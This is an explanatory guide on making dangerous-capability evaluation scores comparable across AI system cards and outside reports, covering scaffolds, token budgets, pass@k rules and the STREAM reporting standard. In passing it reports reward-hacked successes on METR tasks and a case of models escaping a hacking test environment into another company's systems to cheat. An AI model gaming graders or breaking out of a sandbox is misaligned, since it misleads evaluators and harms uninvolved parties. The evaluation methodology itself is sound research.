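# Building comparable score series from inconsistently reported dangerous capability evaluations

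## What a capability score depends on

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person, or the model itself, cause serious harm. Common subjects are breaking into computer systems, advising on work with pathogens, and carrying out AI research without human help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it loosens a constraint that kept a particular actor from causing harm. For example, a model that finds and exploits software flaws may supply the main thing an attacker lacked, while someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still has no centrifuges.

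AI developers run such tests on their own models and publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators run them too. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). METR, a research nonprofit, focuses on long software and research tasks. Its most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

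A single score describes one model, but governments and companies also want to know when a later model will reach a level that calls for stronger safeguards, because safeguards take time to build. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives this lead time as one reason to publish results in detail. To estimate when a model will reach that level, people extrapolate from the scores of successive models. Such a score series is useful only if its scores all measure the same quantity, and evaluators rarely test two generations of models in the same way. Harmonization is the set of choices an analyst makes to render scores from different conditions comparable, or to exclude them.

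### One task from prompt to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. In one task, MOTP, the login page of a small website requires several one-time passwords.

The run starts with a prompt containing the server's address, an instruction to capture the flag there and a list of starter files. The files are a copy of the website's code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. In each round of a Cybench run, the model reads its memory and writes a response ending in a command. The scaffold then executes the command on a Linux machine and adds the output to the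 memory. The memory holds only the original prompt and the last three rounds.

To succeed, the model has to notice that one file reveals the username and password, and that another checks the one-time passwords with a loose equality operator, which treats "true" as equal to almost any text. If the model sends a login request with "true" in place of the one-time passwords, the server accepts it and returns the flag. The model then submits the flag, and a program compares it with the answer key. A run scores 1 if the submission matches or if the flag appears in the output of a command. Any other run scores 0, even if the model finds both flaws but runs out of its 15 rounds one command short of getting the flag.

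Zhang and colleagues also ran the tasks with guidance, as a sequence of questions leading up to the flag. In one such run on MOTP, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered four of five questions correctly and retrieved the flag. The same run scores 1 if only the last question counts and 0.8 if the score is the share of questions answered correctly.

### The conditions behind the number

The published percentage is an average over the whole task suite, the set of tasks behind a score in a particular version. It can be written as a function of eight inputs:

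S(m, v, h, b, k, c, g, e)

| Input | Meaning | Value for GPT-4o's basic Cybench score |
|---|---|---|
| m | model checkpoint | GPT-4o |
| v | task suite version | 40 tasks from four competitions |
| h | scaffold | command line, memory of three rounds |
| b | budget | 15 rounds, with a cap on tokens |
| k | number of attempts | one per task |
| c | counting rule | share of tasks solved without guidance |
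| g | grader | a program that looks for the flag |
| e | elicitation effort | a prompt presenting the task as legitimate security work |

A checkpoint is one saved version of a model during or after training, and a product name can cover several. After its initial report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, AISI received a newer checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on company networks. Scores also depend on safeguards. Some evaluators use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and others switch off protections around the model. The tests in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) ran with cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not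 show what the public could get from those models.

The scaffold and the number of attempts can change a score by as much as a new model does. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench on a single attempt per task. When Zhang and colleagues gave it three attempts and kept the best, it solved 17.5%. With three attempts and a different scaffold that let it type into a simulated terminal, it solved 10.0%. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so these differences amount to two or three tasks and may be partly due to chance. Two standard measures separate single-attempt scores from multiple-attempt scores. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k attempts does.

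The token budget is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process in one attempt. It can have a large effect on scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI experiment on a cyber range in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million.

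Graders make mistakes, and models exploit them through reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to handle METR tasks that take a human expert about 13 hours. Human reviewers then disqualified the reward-hacked successes from the same runs, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. CSIS describes a far more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

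Elicitation is the work put into getting a model to show its full ability on a test. It is the hardest input to record, since much of it is people reading transcripts and fixing what went wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one example. Staff first try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and repair spurious failures. They then launch six runs on each task of a larger test set and check the results for reward hacks and for runs that had too few tokens.

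### Separating the model from everything else

Let C stand for all the inputs except the checkpoint. An older model m₁ has a score under conditions C₁, and a newer model m₂ has one under C₂. The difference between the two published scores splits exactly into two parts:

S(m₂, C₂) − S(m₁, C₁) = [S(m₂, C₁) − S(m₁, C₁)] + [S(m₂, C₂) − S(m₂, C₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model under the old conditions, and the second is the effect of changing everything else while keeping the new model. Measured scores also include random error, because a model that fails a task on one run may solve it on the next.

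Usually nobody has measured S(m₂, C₁), the new model's score under the old conditions, which appears in both brackets. An analyst who has only the two published scores therefore knows the sum of the brackets but not the value of either. To separate them, someone has to run an overlap model, meaning a model measured under both the old and the new conditions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes several. When METR revised its task suite and changed the software that runs it, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes of human work. The model was the same, so the first bracket is zero and the whole rise comes from the changed conditions and chance.

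One overlap model is not always enough to measure the effect of a change in conditions, because the same change can help one model and hurt another. On Cybench's standard scaffold, with the best of three attempts, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 17.5%. With the simulated terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 20.0% and GPT-4o fell to 10.0%, so the gap between the models is either zero or ten points, depending on the scaffold. For the same reason, the split above is not unique. An analyst who instead compares the old and new models under the new conditions may get a different figure for the change in the model.

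### Two quantities a series can track

A score series can track ability under fixed conditions, S(m, C₀), where C₀ is the same for every model. It can also track the best ability anyone could elicit at the time, which is the highest score m could reach with any scaffold, budget and elicitation method then available. The second kind of series still needs the same tasks, number of attempts, counting rule and grader throughout, because otherwise scores from different years would come from different tests. OpenAI makes much the same distinction between a controlled comparison and a claim about capability under strong elicitation.

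AISI's main hacking series uses a fixed setup, with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task for every model. This keeps the results comparable but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that even more would help. Any test gives only a lower bound on the best ability that could be elicited from a model, and the bound is loose wherever scores are still rising with the token budget.

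The best elicitable ability and the score at a small, fixed budget can grow at different rates. If newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones did, the best elicitable ability will grow faster.

### Time horizon and doubling time

A percentage means little apart from its suite, since 60% of easy tasks may be a lesser feat than 20% of hard ones. METR and AISI therefore convert scores into a time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability such as 50% or 80%. They estimate how long each task takes an expert and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to that length. A common form of the curve is

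p = 1 / (1 + (d/H)^β)

where d is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with H at one hour and β at 1. It succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The time the model itself spends does not enter into it.

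The doubling time is how long a fitted exponential trend takes to double. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and its successor, 12 months later, has one of four hours, the horizon has doubled twice and the doubling time is six months. Planning is sensitive to this figure. AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. An eightfold increase (three doublings) takes two years at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one.

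A time horizon still depends on every input in the table. For example, AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's own setup, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The fitted curve also becomes part of the counting rule. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the correction alone lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

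Such choices affect recent models' scores the most because of saturation, which occurs when models score so near a test's ceiling that it no longer separates them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, even under the token cap. With no failures on long tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which the success curve falls. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it was using in May 2026.

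### Forty per cent and sixty per cent

Suppose a developer reports that last year's model solved 48 of 120 hacking tasks (40%) and that this year's model scored 60%. Any one of three changes in the test conditions could produce the whole gap, even if the new model is no more capable.

The developer may have gone from one attempt per task to two, counting a task as solved if either attempt succeeds. A model that solves 96 of 120 tasks half the time and never solves the other 24 averages 48 tasks, or 40%, with one attempt. With two attempts, it averages three quarters of the 96, or 72 tasks, which raises its score to 60%.

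The developer may instead have dropped 40 tasks that would not run on its new infrastructure. If the old model had failed all 40, its 48 successes would now be out of 80 tasks, which is again 60%.

The score may instead have risen because the token budget grew. If 24 of last year's failures were runs that the cap cut off shortly before the end, a larger budget turns them into successes and raises the total from 48 to 72, or 60%. A better model that solved 24 more tasks under the old conditions would have got the same score.

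## What system cards and outside reports disclose

A reader can distinguish the three explanations for the jump from 40% to 60% only if the developer states how many attempts each model had, which tasks it was given and how many tokens it could use. Researchers who audited system cards in 2025 found that developers often left out such details, though those audits deal mostly with biology and chemistry tests. OpenAI's 2026 cards fill some of the gaps but drop tests that earlier cards relied on.

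### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the proposed reporting standard, lists what a developer should state about each test. The first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks and has 28 questions in six groups. STREAM's eight authors (McCaslin and colleagues) include staff of METR, the research centre GovAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and they cite reporting rules in other fields as precedents, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials.

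| Group | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | the capability and threat in question; results that would rule the capability in or out; a sample item with a response |
| Construction and grading | number of items; item type and scoring method; origin and quality control of the grading criteria; who or what graded, how, and with what agreement |
| Elicitation | exact model version; safeguards active during the test; elicitation techniques |
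| Performance | average or maximum score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | human scores, with the sample and its working conditions, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | conclusion and evidence; results that would overturn it; forecasts; time allowed for review before release; disagreements |

Under STREAM, a report earns partial credit on a question by giving a minimum set of details and full credit by also giving most or all of the rest. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a weak test can score well if the developer describes it thoroughly.

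The checklist's groups on grading, elicitation and performance matter most for a score series. The checklist has no separate line for the token budget or the task suite version, so an analyst has to add both.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three authors had helped to write STREAM. It was published after the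 reports, so the developers could not have followed it when writing them.

Some of the 28 questions are alternatives (for example, those on human and automatic graders), which leaves 23 criteria to score. Sixteen of these were met at least in part by at least one report, and eight of the 16 were met in full. The reports met far fewer criteria for individual tests. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, in part or in full, for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

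No report met the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation methods or named concrete results that would overturn its conclusions. Without a sample question, a reader cannot tell what a private test measures. Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons might require isolated facts or a worked-out plan, and a higher score would mean something different in each case. Missing elicitation details are a bigger problem for a score series, because a developer can raise the score by improving its prompts or tools between two models without the report disclosing the change.

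Scores can mislead even when the developer states the test format. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI reported running it as multiple choice with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44%, nine points above o1. The two organisations used slightly different sets of questions. Reed and colleagues think the easier single-answer format may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

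### Attempts and types of test

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared how seven developers described their elicitation. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported pass@12 on capture-the-flag tasks, often pass@1 on tests of AI self-improvement, and consensus@32 on multiple-choice biology questions. Consensus@32 grades the model's most common answer across 32 attempts. A chart of the card's headline percentages would therefore mix three kinds of score.

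Anthropic reported pass@30 on its capture-the-flag tasks, so its hacking scores would not be comparable with OpenAI's either, even if the tasks were the same. Both companies tested helpful-only models. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned no tools or repeated sampling. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no tests.

Differences in the type of test also limit comparison. In a review for the research institute Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined biology tests by eight developers. Benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions with automatic grading, made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest included trials with human participants and other tests whose methods the developers barely described.

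A developer whose tests include a higher share of benchmarks may still disclose less. About four of the ten biology tests Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 were benchmarks, compared with about two of the four OpenAI ran on o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg regard benchmarks as the only type of test that is easy to compare numerically over time and between developers. However, they judged two of the three benchmarks that developers used most to be largely saturated, with VCT the exception. An analyst who keeps only benchmarks may therefore end up mostly with saturated tests.

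### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports results from three hacking tests, each scored by a different rule. On capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI ran 16 attempts and reported pass@12. On CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications, it reported pass@1 over three attempts and ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure problems. On its cyber range, it counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. OpenAI explained each rule but gave most of the scores only in charts and did not state how many capture-the-flag tasks or virology questions it used.

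OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the size of the virology test as 322 questions. Its text gives scores on all four laboratory tests to two decimal places, both as measured and with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI also notes changes in its methods. On ExploitBench, where models turn known browser-engine flaws into working attacks, a revised scoring rule and new infrastructure raised scores slightly above those in the card for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in such engines, OpenAI improved the grader after finding that the public version misjudged some causes. An analyst who combined scores from the two cards without reading these notes would mistake both changes for progress.

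Score series became less continuous. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them, which ended both series. It also reported two biological design tests for the last time and was considering dropping two of the four laboratory tests.

The human reference points also changed. In March, OpenAI compared virology scores with the median expert score of 22.1%. In September, it compared them with 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile. For the laboratory protocol test, OpenAI used 54% both times, but described that figure as the experts' consensus score in March and as their 80th percentile in September. A chart of how far models exceed "the expert level" could therefore change even if every model's score stayed the same.

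OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold from "additional informational assessments", which helps an analyst choose series relevant to decisions about safeguards. However, several tests are new. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one of them, Bio-Probe, which asks a model to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that researchers had not yet made public. A Bio-Probe series can include older models only if someone runs them on the test.

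Outside testers disclose some of the details that are hardest to find in system cards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates on which SecureBio received each version of the model, plots VCT scores from at least ten runs and refers readers to a full technical report. SecureBio tested one checkpoint under several safeguard settings. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant refused 2.1% of requests in a test on evading DNA order screening, while an updated variant refused all of them. An analyst who knows only the checkpoint therefore cannot determine which variant produced a score.

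### A record for each score

These cases suggest a minimum set of fields. The right-hand column fills them in for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a test in which models work out what a program does without its source code. "Not stated" means OpenAI's description of the test does not cover that field.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | the score and its unit | 99.2% |
| Number of tasks | tasks run, and tasks in the full suite | 262 program files, built from 19 programs |
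| Suite version | version or date, answer format, changes | new in this card; no version number |
| Attempts | attempts per task | 4 |
| Counting rule | what counts as success and how attempts combine | all six objectives met; pass@4 |
| Scaffold | name, version, tools | not stated |
| Budget | cap on tokens, rounds or time | not stated |
| Checkpoint | exact version and date | GPT-6 Astra, nothing finer |
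| Safeguards | refusal training, filters, treatment of refusals | not stated |
| Uncertainty | interval, method, number of runs | not stated |
| Who ran it | developer or outside evaluator | OpenAI |
| Origin of the number | document, date, and whether from text or a plot | text of the September 2026 card |

Each distinct measurement needs its own row. GPT-6 Astra has three published scores on the virology test (VCT): OpenAI reports 55.78% as measured and 63.11% with refusals counted as successes, and SecureBio reports 57.8% with refused questions left out. If these shared a single row called "VCT score", an analyst could easily use one kind of score for this model and another kind for the next.

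A record of the counting rule should quote the developer's own wording, because that wording can be ambiguous. OpenAI describes pass@4 on SRE-Bench as the "maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials". This could mean the best of four attempts at each task, or the best of four passes through the whole suite, which would usually give a lower number. Reported scores can also be checked against the number of tasks. A score of 99.2% corresponds to 260 of 262 files, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 68.7% corresponds to 180. All the files come from 19 programs, so they carry less information than 262 unrelated tasks would.

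The choice of checkpoint can determine whether a series rises or falls. On a test of predicting which cells certain coronaviruses can enter, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43. The series falls to 0.42 if the next entry is GPT-6 Astra, but rises to 0.45 if it is Astra's helpful-only version. OpenAI also warns that the scores it prints for older models may come from later versions than those it launched. An analyst should therefore enter an older model's score from each card separately instead of overwriting the earlier entry. The document's date also matters because cards change after publication. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health test that it had misconfigured.

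### Missing fields

An analyst should first ask whoever ran the test for any missing details. Reed and colleagues' exchange with the three safety teams shows that developers can be reached. A benchmark's original paper may also give the number of questions or the usual scoring rule, but an analyst should confirm that the developer used the test unchanged, since OpenAI ran only part of CVE-Bench.

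If no answer comes, the analyst can often work out a range. Suppose a suite has N tasks, the developer ran n of them, and the model solved s. The score on the full suite, S, must then satisfy

s/N ≤ S ≤ (s + N − n)/N

The lower limit assumes that the model would have failed every missing task, and the upper limit assumes that it would have solved them all. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card reports cyber range results for 15 scenarios, but GPT-5.2 Thinking has no result on four of them. It passed seven of the other 11, and its published score of 47% is 7 out of 15, so the four blanks count as failures. If it had passed all four, its score would have been 73%, the same as GPT-5.4's. The gain between the two models is therefore between zero and 27 points. It is probably near the top of that range, because GPT-5.2-Codex, a related model, failed all four scenarios.

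Other gaps allow similar treatment:

- **Attempts.** If any success counts and the number of attempts is unknown, the score is an upper limit on pass@1.
- **Uncertainty.** For a proportion p on n questions, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), provided the questions resemble a random sample from a wider pool. For 55.78% on 322 questions, that gives a 95% interval of about five points either way.
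- **Values from a plot.** The number of runs limits which scores are possible. Three attempts at each of 34 CVE-Bench tasks make 102 runs, so possible scores lie about one percentage point apart, and a reading accurate to within half a point recovers the exact value.

When a report omits the scaffold, token budget or elicitation method, the analyst can rarely estimate a range of possible scores, because nobody can calculate how the model would have done with a different one. The analyst then needs a measurement of how much that condition changes the scores of similar models on the same test. Without one, the analyst should leave the score out of the series. The analyst should also leave out any score whose possible range is wider than the change under study, and any result on an undefined scale. For example, in Anthropic's trial of help with acquiring bioweapons, the threshold for concern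 was five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%, but as Ho and Berg note, Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

The analyst should write the exclusion rules before plotting any trend, because it is tempting to find fault with the records of scores that don't fit. An excluded score stays in the table, with the reason for excluding it, so that the analyst can restore it if the developer later supplies the missing detail.

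## One attempt or many: how successes are counted

Suppose a tester runs a model 16 times on one hacking task and the model succeeds once. Depending on the counting rule, its score for that task may be 6%, 75% or 100%.

### Five counting rules

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent of one another. Pass@1 is then simply p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

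pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

All-of-k gives credit only if every one of k attempts succeeds, which has probability p^k.

Two other rules depend on more than p. In best-of-k with the model choosing, the model makes k attempts and submits the one it judges best. Its score equals pass@1 if it chooses at random and pass@k if it always recognises a success. Under a majority vote, such as consensus@32, only the most common answer is graded. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 40% of the time. The vote will usually be right if the wrong answers are spread evenly over three other options, but usually wrong if they all fall on one.

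| Rule | Score if p = 30% and k = 4 | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | an attacker who gets a single try |
| pass@k | 76% | an attacker who can check success cheaply and try again |
| best-of-k, model choosing | 30% if it chooses at random, up to 76% | a user who can act on only one answer and relies on the model to pick it |
| majority vote | depends on the wrong answers | a user who can repeat a question but cannot check the answer |
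| all-of-k | 0.8% | an operation that fails if any one attempt fails |

Pass@k is a good measure of the threat from someone who has a copy of the target's software, because they can let a model fail in private and use only the exploit that worked. Pass@1 is more suitable when a failed attempt would alert the defender. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives this as one reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench, since some detection systems look for repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses pass@1 on SWE-benchVerified, a test of software repair, because the model cannot see the hidden tests that determine success and so could not use them to pick out a working attempt.

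For an attacker who can retry, cost may matter more than any particular k. AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $20 on average. OpenAI published Irregular's figures for GPT-5.2, which were $3.70 per success for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for evading detection. These figures cover only the challenges that the model solved, so they understate the cost of attacking a target picked at random.

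### Sixteen attempts scored as pass@12

Testers do not know p. They know that c of n attempts succeeded, and from this they can work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include a success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those selections that contain only failures. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that it works only if n is at least k.

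For its April 2025 system card on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran 16 attempts, or rollouts, on each capture-the-flag task and reported "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". If one of the 16 attempts succeeds, the pass@12 estimator gives 1 − C(15, 12) / C(16, 12) = 1 − 455/1,820 = 0.75. If OpenAI instead picks the best 12 attempts for each task, the successful one is always among them and the score is 1. Any success in 16 attempts then earns full credit, so the score is the same as pass@16.

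The two readings differ mainly on tasks the model solved only once, because the estimator already gives 0.95 for two successes in 16 attempts. For a task with success chance p, the average difference is (1 − p)^12 − (1 − p)^16, which peaks at 10.5 percentage points when p is about 7%. Apart from chance, a suite average cannot differ by more than that either. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 59% of professional-level tasks, so the estimator would have given between about 48% and 59%.

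OpenAI repeated the wording in its August and December 2025 cards. If it also kept the same method, the ambiguity affects the level of its series more than the direction. The ambiguity matters more when comparing OpenAI's scores with another developer's pass@12.

OpenAI gives no counting rule in the text of its GPT-5.6 card for the new set of 63 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. If all 63 tasks ran, this cannot be simply the share of tasks solved at least once, because 61 solved tasks would give 96.8% and 60 would give 95.2%. The score could be pass@1, or it could be pass@12 calculated with the estimator, for example if 60 tasks scored 1, one scored 0.95 and two scored 0.

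### Why a suite average does not convert

The formula for pass@k applies to one task, whereas a published score is an average over many. Suppose a model's pass@1 on a suite is 30%. If it has a 30% chance on every task, its pass@12 is 1 − 0.7^12, or 98.6%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@12 is still 30%. Pass@12 therefore can't be calculated from the suite's pass@1 alone.

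An analyst can still find limits. For any single task, pass@k is at least as high as pass@1, so the same holds for the averages. The other limit comes from the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The average of such a curve over many tasks is never higher than its value at the average p. Therefore

pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k

and rearranging gives

1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k) ≤ pass@1 ≤ pass@k

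A pass@12 of 80% is consistent with any pass@1 from 12.6% to 80%. The lower limit applies when all tasks are equally hard for the model, and the upper limit applies when the model solves each task either every time or never.

Such a wide range can make it unclear which of two models ranks higher. On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, o3 scored 59% and o4-mini 41%. If both figures are true pass@12 scores, o3's pass@1 lies between 7% and 59% and o4-mini's between 4% and 41%, so o4-mini, the smaller model, could be more reliable on a single attempt.

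Converting between two similar values of k loses much less. For j smaller than k, the same argument gives

1 − (1 − pass@k)^(j/k) ≤ pass@j ≤ pass@k

A pass@16 of 80% therefore means a pass@12 between 70% and 80%.

All the lower limits assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues assume this too, and note that it excludes methods in which a model learns from earlier attempts, for instance by using error messages to repair its code. With such a method, k attempts can succeed more often than the formula allows, so the chance of success on the first attempt may be below the lower limit. The upper limit still holds, because the first attempt is one of the k.

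### What per-task results would add

Publishing the number of successes on each task would remove most of this uncertainty. Take an invented suite of ten tasks, with 16 attempts at each and these success counts: 16, 16, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0. The same data give very different scores:

| Counting rule | Score |
|---|---|
| all-of-12 | 30.0% |
| pass@1 | 40.0% |
| pass@12, by the estimator | 74.5% |
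| any success in 16 | 80.0% |

With counts like these for every model, an analyst can compute pass@k across the whole series, using any single k up to the smallest number of attempts that any model had at a task. Pass@1 is always possible. A majority vote also requires the answers themselves, and best-of-k with the model choosing also requires a record of its choices.

When k is larger than the number of attempts, the analyst has to predict pass@k. Kazdan and colleagues treat the success chances of the tasks in a suite as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters. They fit it to the success counts and calculate the average pass@k from the fitted curve. The result depends heavily on the curve's shape. With an average success chance of 30%, a beta distribution that puts most tasks near 0 or 1 (parameters 0.3 and 0.7) gives a pass@12 of 64%, while one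 that clusters tasks around the average (parameters 3 and 7) gives 94%. With only one attempt per task, the analyst can estimate the average but not the shape, so this method needs at least some tasks with two or more attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 100 to 200 items in each set. They checked its predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts per item. The predictions were closer to the recorded results than those of two earlier methods, one of which fits a straight line on logarithmic scales and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The researchers also saved attempts by concentrating on the items with the fewest successes so far, since easy items add little information about pass@k when k is large.

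A beta distribution may fit a particular dangerous capability suite badly, and then even unlimited attempts would not bring the prediction to the true value. OpenAI's cyber range had only 15 scenarios in March 2026, very few for fitting a distribution. For a suite of that size, the limits in the previous section are safer than a prediction.

### Sampling error from few attempts

Even with a fixed counting rule, chance can look like progress when there are few attempts. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI model that can operate a computer, failed all 16 attempts at an easy cyber range scenario in its original system card. When OpenAI ran 30 attempts for the GPT-5 card, the agent succeeded once. OpenAI attributed the higher score to the larger number of attempts. If the true success rate is one in 30, the agent would fail all 16 attempts 58% of the time.

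The estimated pass@12 for that scenario rose from 0 to 0.40. If the one success had come in a set of 16 runs, the estimate would have been 0.75. When c is 1, the estimator reduces to k/n, so a single lucky run can greatly change the score of a small suite.

Kazdan and colleagues give the variance of the pass@k estimator for k = 1 and k = n, where n is the number of attempts at a task and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The variance is p(1 − p)/n for pass@1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) for pass@n. With 16 attempts and a p of 5%, the standard error is about 5 points for pass@1 and 50 points for pass@16. Averaging over 100 such tasks divides both by ten. On tasks that the model solves half the time, pass@1 is noisier, with a standard error of about 12 points compared with less than half a point for pass@16. A pass@k score with a large k is therefore noisiest on tasks that a model has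 only just begun to solve, which are often the most important ones for early warning.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, as AISI's cyber range results show. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 completed one of the ranges, The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives 3 of 10. The two figures do not conflict, because a result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the range in 7 of 10 attempts. If it and GPT-5.5 had the same true rate, a gap of five or more successes in either direction would appear in at most about 4% of comparisons. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

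Published error bars may leave out part of the uncertainty. OpenAI calculates its intervals for pass@1 by resampling the attempts at each problem. It warns that this captures the randomness of repeated attempts but not all the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too narrow. If a model solves a problem on all four attempts, every resample also shows four successes, and that problem adds nothing to the interval's width.

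Running each task more times reduces the error from the randomness of runs, but not the error from having few tasks, which only a larger suite can reduce. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), a plan to extend an earlier study of hacking tasks, proposes three to five runs per model and task instead of one. Going from one run to four halves the error from randomness.

### A change of rule in mid-series

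Irregular reports two kinds of score for the same runs, so its results show how a change of counting rule would affect a series. On CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 10 challenges at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 9, according to OpenAI's Astra card. Their average success rates were 27% and 59%. The gain is about 30 points under either rule. A series that switched from "solved at least once" to the average would go from 60% to 59% and hide the gain. A series that switched the other way would go from 27% to 90%, about twice the actual gain.

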